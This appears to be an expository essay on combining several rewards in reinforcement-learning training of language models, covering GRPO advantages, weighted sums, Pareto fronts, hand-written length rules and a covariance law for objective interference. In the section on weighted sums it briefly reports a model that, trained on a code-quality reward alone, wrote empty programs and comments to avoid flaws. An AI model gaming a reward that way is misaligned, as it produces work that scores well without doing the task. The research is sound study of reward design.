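# Fixed reward weights, hand-written combination rules and new objectives in language model training

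## Several rewards, one number, and what counts as a new objective

A large language model is a program that continues text. It computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) based on the text so far, draws a token, and repeats. Pretraining on a very large amount of text produces these probabilities, and a shorter round of training on example answers gets the model to respond to instructions. Developers usually then continue with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers, a scoring procedure grades them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more probable.

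This is easy to describe when only one thing matters, such as whether the final answer to a maths problem is correct. Usually several things matter, and a good answer might have to be correct, short and safe. Each of these is an *objective*, and each has its own *reward*, the number that scores one response on that objective. The objectives that one training run optimises together form the *objective set*. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a single number per response, so someone has to decide how to combine the rewards. Most developers use a weighted sum and choose the weights before training. Others write a formula for their particular rewards, such as a length penalty that applies only to correct answers. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, claim that both practices limit generalisation to new objectives.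 How far that is right depends largely on what "generalisation" means here and, more basically, on how training uses the single number.

### From a score to a change in the model

Write $x$ for a prompt, $y$ for a response and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ produces $y$ when given $x$. A reward $r(x,y)$ can come from a learned model of human preferences or from a mechanical check, such as comparing the final answer with a known one or running a test suite on generated code. The oldest recipe for turning rewards into parameter changes is REINFORCE, from 1992:

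$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big]$$

The gradient on the right is the direction in parameter space that makes response $y$ more probable, and the reward sets how far to move in it. (The version in Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a survey of these methods, also divides by the length of the response.)

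The formula is noisy when it uses raw rewards. If all rewards are positive, the update pushes up the probability of every sampled response, and only the differences between these pushes matter. Subtracting a comparison level from the reward reduces this noise. The result is the *advantage*, which measures how much better a response scored than the comparison level. Responses above the level become more probable, and those below it become less probable. As long as the level does not depend on the response, subtracting it does not change the average update, because probabilities sum to one and pushing all responses up equally has no effect.

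Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), long the standard method for language models, gets the comparison level from a second network of about the same size as the model itself, which has to be trained alongside it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper way, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO. It samples a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt and compares them with each other:

$$J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\operatorname*{avg}_{i}\ \operatorname*{avg}_{t}\ \big(\min(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \bar\rho_{i,t}A_i)-\beta D_{i,t}\big)\Big],\qquad A_i=\frac{r_i-m}{s}$$

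The two averages run over the responses $i$ in the group and over the tokens $t$ of each response. Most of the other terms keep the update steps small. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ compares the probability of token $t$ under the current model with its probability under the model that sampled it, and $\bar\rho_{i,t}$ is that ratio clipped to the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$, which removes the incentive to push it far from 1. The important term for combining rewards is the advantage $A_i$, where $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. For example, if only the first of four responses to a maths problem is correct, the rewards might be 1, 0, 0, 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation about 0.43, so the correct response gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all four are correct, every advantage is zero and the model learns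 nothing from that prompt.

The last term, $\beta D_{i,t}$, is a penalty for drifting from a *reference model*, usually the model before reinforcement learning. $D$ estimates the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and $\beta$ sets the penalty's weight. The penalty guards against text that scores well but is otherwise useless. The *DeepSeekMath* team set $\beta$ to 0.04 and sampled 64 responses per question, while Lu and colleagues used 0.001 and 8. Wang and colleagues report that some recent recipes, including those for OLMo 3 and Magistral, omit the penalty. When it is kept, it acts rather like another objective with its own weight, and changing the reward weights also shifts the balance between the rewards and the penalty.

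### The weighted sum

With several rewards, the problem is at first several problems. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) writes it as one maximisation per reward, all over the same model, and points out that in general no single model solves them all. The same paper calls the weighted sum the "dominant practical workaround". Collect the $K$ rewards of a response into a reward vector $\boldsymbol{r} = (r_1, \dots, r_K)$ and choose a weight vector $\boldsymbol{w} = (w_1, \dots, w_K)$. The single training reward is then

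$$R(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, r_k(x,y)$$

and $R$ takes the place of $r$ in the formulas above. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, use a broader definition, in which any function from the reward vector to one score counts as a scalarisation. A weighted sum is the simplest such function, and a hand-written rule that computes one score from several rewards is another. Either way the individual rewards disappear before GRPO computes an advantage.

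Only the proportions of the weights matter much. If all of them are multiplied by ten, GRPO's division by the spread of the rewards cancels the factor, so the usual convention that weights sum to one loses nothing.

The proportions themselves can matter a great deal. For maths problems, Lu and colleagues score accuracy by exact match with the known answer, brevity by comparing the length of the response with the average length of earlier ones, and clarity by looking for explicit step words such as "first" and "second". (That is a fairly thin stand-in for clarity, and a reminder that training works on the reward, whatever the objective's name.) Each reward is 0 or 1. Two of the weightings they test are 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.25, 0.375, 0.375, in the order accuracy, brevity, clarity. Here is what those weightings do to two made-up responses:

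| Response | Accuracy | Brevity | Clarity | Sum with 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | Sum with 0.25, 0.375, 0.375 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct, long, steps marked | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| B: wrong, short, steps marked | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

If these two were the whole group, GRPO would give A an advantage of +1 and B −1 under the accuracy-heavy weighting, and the reverse under the other. With the same responses and rewards, training would reinforce the correct answer under the first weighting and the short wrong one under the second. Even putting half the weight on accuracy does not always favor the correct answer, because without its step words A would score 0.5, the same as B.

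### Comparing outcomes without choosing weights

Researchers borrow two ideas from multi-objective optimisation to judge whether one training run went better than another without first deciding how much accuracy they would give up for brevity.

The *Pareto front* is the set of outcomes in which no objective can improve without another getting worse. Suppose four trained models have these average rewards for accuracy and brevity: P (0.9, 0.2), Q (0.6, 0.6), S (0.3, 0.8) and T (0.5, 0.5). Q beats T on both objectives, so nobody who cares only about these two has a reason to pick T. Among P, Q and S, any gain on one objective means a loss on the other, so these three make up the front. The front depends on which models are being compared. A fifth model at (0.95, 0.85) would replace all three, because it beats each of them on both objectives.

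The other is *hypervolume*, which turns a front into one number. It is the size of the region of outcomes that the set matches or beats, measured from a reference point that every outcome at least matches, here (0, 0). In two dimensions this is the area under a staircase. P contributes a rectangle of 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, Q adds 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 above it, and S adds 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 on top, for a total of 0.48. T adds nothing because its rectangle lies inside Q's. A new model at (0.7, 0.5) would add a corner of 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 between P and Q, raising the total to 0.51. This increase is the model's *hypervolume contribution*. With three objectives the areas become volumes.

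Hypervolume isn't entirely free of weights, because somebody has to choose the reference point, and that choice decides how much credit the extreme models get. If the reference point moves to an accuracy of 0.3, on the view that anything less accurate is worthless, S contributes nothing, while P contributes as much as before. Rescaling the rewards matters less for comparisons, since stretching one axis multiplies every area by the same factor.

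### The claim and its three grounds

Lu and colleagues write that earlier methods for training models to write better code or shorter solutions to maths problems rely on fixed weighted sums or human-defined (hand-written) interpolation rules, "limiting their generalizability to new objectives". They add that, to their knowledge, no unified toolkit automatically guides training across arbitrary sets of objectives. They propose *automatic weighting* instead, in which training signals rather than a person determine how much each reward counts.

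The paper's introduction gives three objections to fixed weights and hand-written rules. First, objectives differ in how hard they are to learn, so an easy one reaches *saturation* (it has almost nothing left to gain) while fixed weights keep giving it the same share of the training effort. Second, a weighted sum with fixed weights misses the parts of the Pareto front that curve inwards. Third, hand-written rules lack flexibility and "cannot generalize to new objectives or different tasks", which is a stronger wording than the one above.

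The complaints about unequal difficulty and the missing stretches of the front concern fixed weights on an unchanging set of objectives. If correct, they would apply even to a developer who never added an objective. Showing that fixed weights do not generalise, rather than just that they are wasteful, requires a further premise, that the right weights for an old set stop being right when the set changes. That premise is plausible but needs its own evidence. Only the complaint about hand-written rules mentions new objectives, and the paper offers no experiment to support it. Its baselines are three fixed weightings and PAMA, another automatic method, with no hand-written rule among them.

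The argument about difficulty also depends on how the rewards behave. Objectives do differ in pace. When Lu and colleagues trained a model on brevity alone, it reached its best brevity at around step 165, whereas a model trained on clarity alone reached its best clarity only after step 240. But an objective wastes training effort only if its reward has stopped improving on average and still differs between responses. If every response in a group scores 1 on a reward, that reward adds the same constant to every sum. GRPO removes the constant when it subtracts the group mean, so the objective takes up no training effort, whatever its weight. The complaint therefore has much less force for a pass-or-fail check that every response passes. It can more easily apply to a brevity reward defined against a running average length, since some responses will fall on either side of the average long after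 it has settled.

### Four meanings of "generalise"

Suppose a team has trained a model on accuracy, brevity and clarity, and is happy with the reward weights. People describe at least four different things that could happen next as a test of generalisation.

1. **New weights on the same objectives.** A customer wants shorter answers and will accept a few more mistakes. The rewards stay as they are and only the proportions change.
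2. **An objective added to the set.** The team now wants safety as well. The reward vector has four entries and the weight vector has three, so the weighted sum is undefined until somebody supplies a fourth number.
3. **A wholly different set.** The team turns to database code and cares about whether a query returns the right result and whether it resists attack. Little or nothing of the old weighting applies.
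4. **The same set on another model or dataset.** The rewards and the weights stay put, and the model or the problems change.

Many papers address the first case, which they call steerability, by training models that users can adjust across a range of weights. Lu and colleagues distinguish this work from their own aim of teaching one model several things in a single run. Their claim is about cases 2 and 3. "New objectives" most naturally means an addition to the set, and "arbitrary objective sets" means a different set. The remark about "different tasks" is close to case 4 but not quite the same.

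The paper's own tests match this only in part. The generalisability tests apply the methods to a second collection of maths problems and to three further model families with the same three objectives (case 4), and to SafeSQL, a database code benchmark with two objectives, accuracy and security (case 3). Each is a fresh training run with its own rewards in place from the start. Together they show that the procedure runs on more than one set of objectives. No experiment adds an objective to a set on which the model or the weights had already been trained, so the paper does not test its claim about "new objectives" in the most natural sense of the phrase.

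Case 4 is harder than it sounds. Lu and Jiang trained several small models on the same three maths objectives with ten weighting methods, including their own. On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, eight of the ten improved brevity and clarity but reduced accuracy. They call this pattern *interference*, where one objective declines while training on the combined reward improves another. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, under the same training procedure, eight of the ten improved all three objectives. Weights that suit one model are therefore weak evidence about what will suit another, even when the objectives stay the same. A developer who adds an objective and changes the base model at the same time, as happens with most new releases, faces both problems and will have trouble telling them apart.

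Claims about generalisation can refer to the weighted-sum formula, the weights in it, the trained model or the method that sets the weights. The formula extends to any number of objectives by adding a term for each, but the existing weights may no longer work after the addition. The trained model may or may not do well on an *unseen objective*, meaning one with its own reward that was not used to train the model or to choose the weights or the combination rule. An automatic method might find good weights for the new set of objectives even if nothing carries over from the old set. People who say that fixed weights fail to generalise usually mean the weights themselves, while people who say that automatic weighting generalises usually mean the method, so both claims can be true. Even with automatic weighting, somebody still has to write a reward for the new objective before any method can weigh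 it.

### The price of searching again

If fixed weights stop working when a developer adds a new term to the weighted sum, the developer can try other weights and keep those that give the best model. The weights' failure to generalise therefore mainly means more training runs. The one exception is a trade-off on a part of the Pareto front that no fixed weights select.

The compute needed to search for good weights grows quickly with the number of objectives. If the weights sum to one and vary in steps of 0.1, there are $\binom{10+K-1}{K-1}$ ways to distribute the ten tenths among $K$ objectives. Lu and colleagues report an average of 14 hours per run on eight Nvidia H200 chips with the simpler of their two methods. That method adds an evaluation and a multiplication to each step of ordinary fixed-weight training, so a fixed-weight run should take about as long or slightly less.

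| Objectives | Weightings in steps of 0.1 | Those with every weight above zero | Days for all weightings on one eight-chip machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 9 | 6 |
| 3 | 66 | 36 | 39 |
| 4 | 286 | 84 | 167 |
| 5 | 1,001 | 126 | 584 |

As the third column shows, a developer may not need to try every weighting counted in the second. Of the 1,001 weightings for five objectives, 875 leave out at least one objective, and a developer who wants all five would skip those. But a step of 0.1 is coarse when the average weight is 0.2, and one run per weighting may not be enough. Lu and colleagues repeated each REINFORCE run three times because results varied so much between runs with identical settings.

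In practice, nobody searches the full grid. The same paper tries three weightings. One can start with a coarse grid, stop bad runs early, or search on a small model and carry the result to a large one. Lu and Jiang provide modest support for the last idea. They found that Qwen3-Base improved on all three objectives at both 1.7B and 8B, while accuracy fell on both the 1.5B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5. This is evidence about whether interference occurs within a model family, but it gives little information about which exact weights are best.

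Going from three objectives to four increases the number of weightings on a grid with steps of 0.1 from 66 to 286. The 66 that give the new objective zero weight are the old runs, which leaves 220 new ones. If the old proportions still suit the old objectives, however, only the new objective's share has to be found, and nine runs cover every step from 0.1 to 0.9. For example, weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 become 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2 when the new objective gets 0.2. Whether nine runs are enough or all 220 are needed depends on whether the new objective disturbs the balance among the old ones, and that difference is most of why the claim about fixed weights matters.

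The more elaborate method of Lu and colleagues, which recomputes the weights from gradients during training, takes 24 hours per run on the same hardware, less than twice the 14 hours above. If one such run found weights as good as a search would, it would use less compute than even the nine-run search, and far less than the grid.

A developer can't estimate the cost of finding a good hand-written rule by counting the settings in a grid, because some of the choices aren't numerical. If a length penalty applies only to correct answers, she can tune its strength like a weight, but she can't determine by tuning it whether a safety reward should also apply only to correct answers or to all answers. Someone has to decide that, write the new formula, and pay for the runs that test it.

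## Hand-written rules for combining rewards

Lu and colleagues cite four earlier systems as examples of the practices they criticise. They list two under fixed weights. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, train models to write code that works and has no security flaws, and Kimi Team, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi k1.5*, describe a reasoning model from Moonshot AI. They list the other two under heuristic rules. Zhang and Zuo (2025), in *GRPO-LEAD*, and Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, all want correct maths solutions of a suitable length.

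The formulas don't fit the division between fixed weights and heuristic rules very well. One of the "heuristic rules" is a plain weighted sum, and one of the "fixed weights" systems makes the value of a short answer depend on whether the answer is correct. It is more useful to compare the formulas by their components, which behave quite differently when the objectives change. Some formulas have a penalty in fixed units, such as a set amount per token. Some score a response relative to the others in its group. Most have a condition, for instance that brevity counts only if the answer is correct.

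### Weighted sums and their units

The simplest formula of the four belongs to Yao and colleagues. A detector examines each program without running it and gives a quality reward of 1 if it finds no flaw and 0 otherwise. The functionality reward is the share of unit tests that the program passes. The training reward is

$$r = \alpha\, r_{\text{quality}} + (1-\alpha)\, r_{\text{function}}$$

unless the program fails to run, in which case it is −1. The paper gives no number for $\alpha$, but the caption of its overview figure describes the two rewards as averaged, which makes $\alpha$ one half. The team needed both rewards because, in early experiments with the quality reward alone, the model learned to write empty programs and comments, which contain no flaws. Averaging treats a clean security check and a full set of passed tests as equally valuable. It also still gives 0.5 to a program that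 runs, contains no flaw and fails every test. But both rewards go from 0 to 1, so nobody has to convert one into the units of the other.

Aggarwal and Welleck do have to convert. They want a model that reasons for as long as the user asks, so they add a target length $n^*$ to every training problem, drawn evenly from 100 to 4,000 tokens. If $n$ is the length of the response and $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

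$$r = c - \alpha\,|n^* - n|, \qquad \alpha = 0.0003$$

This is a weighted sum with fixed weights. The constant sets how important length is and also puts length error, measured in tokens, on the same scale as correctness. At 0.0003 per token, a correct answer offsets a length error of about 3,333 tokens, so a correct response scores higher than a wrong one that hits the target exactly, unless the correct response misses the target by more than that.

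During training the limit was about 4,000 tokens, so a miss of 3,333 was possible only when the target lay near one end of the range, and a correct answer nearly always outscored a wrong one. Aggarwal and Welleck explain that a lower $\alpha$ favours correctness and a higher one favours the target length, and say they did no extensive tuning. Their value suits the 4,000-token limit, but the model they started from had trained with a limit of 24,000. With that limit, a correct answer could miss its target by 10,000 tokens and score −2, well below a wrong answer of the right length. The constant can therefore stop working when responses get longer, even if no new objective is added.

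### Scores relative to the group

A length that is wasteful for an easy problem may be necessary for a hard one. Zhang and Zuo object to predefined length targets for this reason, and compare each response only with other responses to the same problem. They take the correct responses in a group, compute the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of their lengths, and set

$$r = \begin{cases} \exp(-\alpha z) & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ -1 & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases} \qquad z = \frac{n-\mu}{\sigma}, \quad \alpha = 0.05$$

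A correct answer gets 1.05 if it is one standard deviation shorter than average and 0.95 if it is one standard deviation longer. Zhang and Zuo describe 0.05 as moderate and say they lacked the compute for a formal search over their constants.

Kimi Team and colleagues use the shortest and longest responses in the group as the yardstick:

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{n - n_{\min}}{n_{\max} - n_{\min}}$$

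A correct answer gets a length reward of $\lambda$, which ranges from 0.5 for the shortest response to −0.5 for the longest. A wrong answer gets $\min(0, \lambda)$, so length can only lower its reward. The team adds the length reward to the main reward with a fixed weight, but only after an initial phase of training without it. They don't give the weight's value when describing the formula. If the main reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, any weight below 2 keeps every correct response ranked above every wrong one, because even the longest correct response has a positive total and no wrong response does.

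Neither formula sets a fixed penalty per token. The more recent *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* also rescales the reward relative to the group instead of subtracting a fixed length penalty. The drawback is that a relative score can ignore how much the answers differ in length. If a group has only two correct answers, Zhang and Zuo's formula gives them 1.05 and 0.95 whether they differ by ten tokens or by two thousand.

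### Conditions

Aggarwal and Welleck also train a second version of their model, for users who want to set a maximum length rather than an exact one. Its reward is a product:

$$r = c \cdot \operatorname{clip}\big(\alpha\,(n^* - n) + 0.5,\ 0,\ 1\big)$$

The clip keeps the length score between 0 and 1, and multiplying by $c$ sets the reward of every wrong answer to zero. The 0.5 is there so that a correct answer slightly over the limit still scores higher than a wrong one. The paper gives $\alpha$ = 0.0003 only for the exact-length formula. If the same value applies here, a correct answer scores 0.5 at the limit and zero once it is about 1,667 tokens over.

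Here are all the length formulas applied to four made-up responses to one problem, with a target or limit of 1,000 tokens where the formula needs one:

| Response | Aggarwal and Welleck, exact length | Aggarwal and Welleck, maximum length | Zhang and Zuo | Kimi Team and colleagues, length reward only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 1,000 tokens | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.05 | 0.33 |
| Correct, 3,000 tokens | 0.40 | 0 | 0.95 | −0.33 |
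| Wrong, 500 tokens | −0.15 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Wrong, 3,500 tokens | −0.75 | 0 | −1 | −0.50 |

The exact-length formula is the only one that has no condition and the only one that gives one wrong answer a higher reward than another purely for being closer to the target length. Kimi's formula penalises long wrong answers but neither rewards nor penalises short ones, and the other two formulas give wrong answers the same reward whatever their length.

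No choice of weights can reproduce this. Let $b$ be 1 for a short response and 0 for a long one. Shortening a response adds $w_b$ to the weighted sum $w_c c + w_b b$ whether the answer is right or wrong, but it adds 1 to the product $c \cdot b$ only if the answer is right. Automatic weighting has the same limitation if it applies the same weights to every response in a batch, because changing $w_b$ changes the value of brevity for right and wrong answers alike.

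A large enough weight on accuracy guarantees that correct answers outrank wrong ones, but it doesn't help when every answer in the group is wrong. GRPO then reinforces the shortest wrong answers at full strength. Multiplying the rewards instead gives every answer in such a group a reward of zero, so the model learns nothing from it, which is presumably what the designer wants.

In the earlier example with accuracy, brevity and clarity, the short wrong response won by 0.75 to 0.625 when accuracy had a weight of 0.25. If brevity had counted only for correct answers, the wrong response would have dropped to 0.375 and lost. The designer can add this condition because they know that a short wrong answer is useless for the task, which they couldn't learn from any statistic of the rewards.

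A developer can still combine conditions with automatic weighting by putting the condition inside a reward, though someone still has to write that rule by hand. Lu and colleagues score each of their maths objectives by what they call heuristic rules, so they could redefine the brevity reward as "correct and short" and leave their weighting method unchanged.

Conditions can also have effects that their designers didn't intend. Zhang and Zuo give wrong answers −1 instead of 0 to discourage guessing, and argue that the expected reward is then positive only if the answer is more likely right than wrong. But GRPO cancels any shift or rescaling of the rewards, so rewards of 1 and −1 lead to the same advantages as rewards of 1 and 0. The −1 does change the influence of length. It doubles the gap between right and wrong answers but not the differences between short and long correct ones, so brevity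 counts for about half as much in groups that contain both right and wrong answers. Consistent with this, adding the penalty raised accuracy on problems from the 2024 AIME, an American maths competition, from 45.8% to 47.0%, and average length from 5,323 to 6,104 tokens.

### From tokens to security warnings

Suppose a team adapts Aggarwal and Welleck's exact-length formula to code. They replace the token count with the number of warnings a security checker raises, set the target to zero and keep the coefficient of 0.0003. In the original formula, missing the requested length by 1,000 tokens lowers the reward by 0.3. In the new one, five warnings, the most this checker ever raises, lower the reward by 5 × 0.0003 = 0.0015. To make five warnings lower it by 0.3, the team would need a coefficient of 0.06, which is 200 times larger.

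With GRPO, how much security counts depends on the other programs in the group. Suppose a group has two wrong programs with no warnings, one correct program with no warnings and one correct program with five. The correct programs get advantages of 1.0015 and 0.9985, so training reinforces both about equally and security makes no practical difference. If instead all four programs are correct and have zero, one, two and five warnings, their rewards lie between 0.9985 and 1. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of these rewards, which is only about 0.0006, so the advantages are 1.07, 0.53, 0 and −1.60. The division cancels the security coefficient, so security counts in full. Implementations add a small constant to the standard deviation, which weakens this effect unless the constant is far below 0.0006.

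The coefficient therefore matters only in groups that contain both right and wrong answers. If a model solves a problem 80% of the time and training samples eight responses, all eight are correct in about 17% of groups. The badly scaled penalty works in those groups but does almost nothing in nearly all the others. It also works on problems that the model never solves, but there it reinforces the incorrect programs with the fewest warnings, which would strongly favor the empty programs that Yao and colleagues saw.

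Kimi's formula needs no new coefficient inside it. It gives the four correct programs 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and −0.5, and the weight outside it can stay the same because the scores cover the same range as before. In this respect, relative scores carry over better than penalties in fixed units. However, if three programs have no warnings and the fourth has one, the fourth gets −0.5, as if it had five. If three have five warnings and the fourth has four, the fourth gets 0.5, as if it had none. This is tolerable for length, because nobody knows in advance how long a good solution has to be. For security, the right number of warnings is zero, and a program with four isn't good just because the others have five. The team should probably use a fixed scale for security, such as the share of checks that a program passes.

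Whether the conditions carry over depends on their form. Multiplying the security score by correctness, as in the maximum-length formula, would give the model no reason to avoid flaws in programs that don't work. That may be acceptable for code that nobody will run, but a harmful answer to a medical question is no less harmful if it is wrong. Kimi's $\min(0, \lambda)$ suits the medical case better because it would still penalize a wrong answer for being unsafe, while giving it no reward for being safe.

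### What happened when designers changed the objective

The strongest evidence against "cannot generalize" comes from one of the four systems that Lu and colleagues cite. Yao and colleagues used their formula on three benchmarks with different quality objectives. SecCodePLT+ tests for 17 classes of security flaw, SafeSQL for database queries that an attacker could hijack, and APPS+ for maintainability, such as complete and consistent type annotations. Only the detector changed. The table gives the share of programs that passed both the tests and the quality check, for the largest model (7 billion parameters):

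| Benchmark | Before training | Trained on tests only | Trained on quality only | Trained on the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecCodePLT+ | 11% | 29% | 29% | 62% |
| SafeSQL | 59% | 4% | 64% | 86% |
| APPS+ | 11% | 12% | 54% | 62% |

On all three, the sum did better than either reward alone. The second column also shows how far results on an objective can fall when the reward leaves it out. With the test reward alone, the share of SafeSQL programs that passed the security check fell from 88% to 6%. Moving from hijacked queries to type annotations introduces a new objective in a fairly plain sense. Lu and colleagues used a separate training run on SafeSQL to show that their automatic methods generalise. Each benchmark here also had its own training run, so by the same standard the fixed sum generalises too.

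I would not conclude much from this, because the rewards made the transfer easy. There are only two, and both run from 0 to 1 on every benchmark. Yao and colleagues also don't report whether they adjusted $\alpha$ between benchmarks, so the averaging in their figure is the only sign that they didn't.

Only Zhang and Zuo come close to adding an objective while keeping the old ones. After a round of training on worked solutions, their 14-billion-parameter model tended to repeat itself, so in the last stage of reinforcement learning they added a reward of −1.5 for repeated phrases and removed the length reward. Between the first stage and the last, accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 62.9% to 65.0% and the average length fell from 8,790 to 8,267 tokens, although a stage of training on harder problems in between also contributed. They did not test whether the old rule would still have worked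 with the extra term. They had to notice the repetition, write a term for it, choose its value and decide what to drop. An automatic method would have spared them only the choice of value.

Aggarwal and Welleck tested length control on different tasks with the same objectives throughout. Their exact-length model, trained only on maths, missed the requested length by an average of about 3% on maths problems, 21% on general reasoning tests and 41% on general knowledge questions, so the control carried over, but imprecisely. Longer training with the same objectives roughly halved the error on general reasoning, to 11%, which suggests that the formula was not the main obstacle.

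In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) returned to the simplest length penalty, cutting responses off at a limit, and attributed the loss of accuracy to inadequate optimisation rather than to the simplicity of the penalty. If they are right, a rule that does badly on a new task may be a good rule tested in a poorly tuned training run, and comparisons between rules are hard to interpret when they ignore the rest of the training set-up.

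Hand-written rules can therefore be adapted to new objectives without starting from scratch, so "cannot generalize" is too strong. A penalty in fixed units needs a new constant when the units or their range change, and someone has to check that a condition still makes sense. Both take work, and a careless transfer can fail without any obvious sign, as with the security warnings.

### Rules that adjust themselves

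Some hand-written rules already respond to how training is going. Zhang and Zuo multiply each advantage by a factor that depends on the share $\rho$ of correct answers in the group:

$$w(\rho) = 0.4 + \frac{1.1}{1 + \exp\big(10\,(\rho - 0.75)\big)}$$

Positive advantages are multiplied by $w(\rho)$ and negative ones by $w(1-\rho)$. This is meant to give more weight to rare correct answers to hard problems and to wrong answers to easy ones. If one answer in eight is correct, its advantage increases by half. As the model improves on a problem, $\rho$ rises and the factor for correct answers falls automatically.

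The four constants in the formula are still set by hand, and the explanation in terms of hard and easy problems doesn't cover how the factor interacts with the length reward. When all eight answers are correct, those longer than average get negative advantages. The formula multiplies these by 1.50 and the positive advantages of the shorter answers by 0.48. On problems the model has mastered, training therefore pushes long correct answers down about three times as hard as it would if both factors were 0.48.

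He, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *SAW*, leave more to the data. For each reward they divide the standard deviation in the current batch by the mean, and each reward's weight is its share of the total:

$$w_k = \frac{\sigma_k/\mu_k}{\sum_l \sigma_l/\mu_l}$$

A pass-or-fail reward that half the responses earn has a ratio of 1, and one that 90% of them earn has a ratio of 0.33. These two rewards get weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and the second weight keeps falling as the share of responses that earn its reward approaches 100%. The calculation uses only numbers that training has already produced, and it added less than 3% to the time for each step in the team's measurements.

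People still write the reward functions and can add priority weights if one objective matters more. They also choose each reward's scale, which affects its weight. The ratio of standard deviation to mean makes sense only when the mean is positive, so the designer must supply a minimum for the method to subtract from any reward that can be zero or negative. Adding the same number to every score also changes the ratio, though it has no effect on GRPO with fixed weights. Suppose two rewards both have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, so each gets half the weight. If the designer adds 5 to every score on one of them, its ratio halves and its weight drops to a third, although the responses and their order are the same.

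He and colleagues acknowledge this dependence on the starting point of the scale. They tested the method with two rewards at a time: format and correctness for calls to software tools, and quality and conciseness for summaries. They leave three or more objectives to later work.

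## How adding an objective changes the effect of the old weights

A developer who adds an objective may be able to keep the old weights in the same proportions and use only the nine-run search. This depends on how the rewards vary together across the model's responses. Lu and Jiang derive a formula for this.

### The covariance law

Take one prompt. The model gives response $y$ the probability $p(y)$, and $s(y)$ is the combined score of that response. Lu and Jiang start from an idealised update, in which the new probabilities $q$ maximise the expected score minus a penalty for moving away from $p$:

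$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[s] - \frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

The step size $\eta$ sets how cheap it is to move. The solution multiplies each old probability by an exponential of the score and rescales so that the total is one:

$$q(y) = \frac{p(y)\,e^{\eta s(y)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p}[e^{\eta s}]}$$

For a small step, $e^{\eta s}$ is close to $1 + \eta s$, and the denominator is close to $1 + \eta \bar s$, where $\bar s$ is the average score. That leaves

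$$q(y) \approx p(y)\,\big[1 + \eta\,(s(y) - \bar s)\big]$$

so a response gains probability in proportion to how far it scores above average. To find out what happens to objective $m$, multiply both sides by its reward $r_m(y)$ and add up over all responses:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[r_m] - \mathbb{E}_{p}[r_m] \approx \eta \sum_y p(y)\, r_m(y)\,(s(y) - \bar s) = \eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_m, s)$$

The covariance on the right is positive if responses with a high combined score tend to do well on objective $m$, and negative if they tend to do badly. The approximation error shrinks with the square of the step size. Averaging over prompts gives the law for the whole model.

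If the combined score is a weighted sum, the covariance splits into one term per objective:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(r_m, s) = \sum_j w_j\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_m, r_j)$$

We call this total the *push* on objective $m$. One term is the objective's own weight times the variance of its reward, since the covariance of a reward with itself is its variance. The other terms come from the other objectives, so a new objective adds a term to the push on every old one, unless the two rewards are uncorrelated.

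Lu and Jiang extend the law to clipped updates such as GRPO's. Clipping deletes some terms from the update. The objective still doesn't decline at first order if the deleted part is smaller than the improvement the objective would have had without clipping.

### An invented example with three rewards

Suppose a model gets 72% of its answers to a prompt right, so accuracy has a variance of 0.20. Suppose also that the covariance between accuracy and clarity is 0.02. If each has a weight of 0.5, the push on accuracy is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.11.

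The team then adds brevity, whose covariance with accuracy is −0.12, as it would be if half of the responses were short and 48% of the short ones and 96% of the long ones were correct. With equal thirds, the push on accuracy falls to (0.20 + 0.02 − 0.12) / 3 = 0.033. If the team keeps the old weights at 0.5 each and gives brevity a weight above about 0.92, or 48% of the new total, the push turns negative and training makes the model less accurate.

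For the other objectives, the table uses assumed variances of 0.15 for clarity and 0.25 for brevity, and an assumed covariance of −0.01 between them. Accuracy and clarity have equal weights in every row.

| Brevity's share of the total weight | Push on accuracy | Push on clarity | Push on brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.110 | 0.085 | −0.065 |
| One fifth | 0.064 | 0.066 | −0.002 |
| One third | 0.033 | 0.053 | 0.040 |
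| One half | −0.005 | 0.038 | 0.093 |

Before the team added brevity, training improved accuracy somewhat faster than clarity. With each of the three objectives weighted at one third, it improves clarity faster, although accuracy and clarity still have equal weights. To restore the old ratio between their rates of improvement while keeping brevity and clarity equally weighted, the team would have to give accuracy about 1.6 times the weight of clarity. The nine-run search can't find this setting because it keeps the weights of accuracy and clarity equal.

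If brevity had been uncorrelated with both old rewards, their effects would have shrunk by the same factor and the old proportions would still have been right. Before training, a team can estimate roughly which case applies by scoring a batch of the current model's responses with the new reward and computing the covariances between rewards within each prompt.

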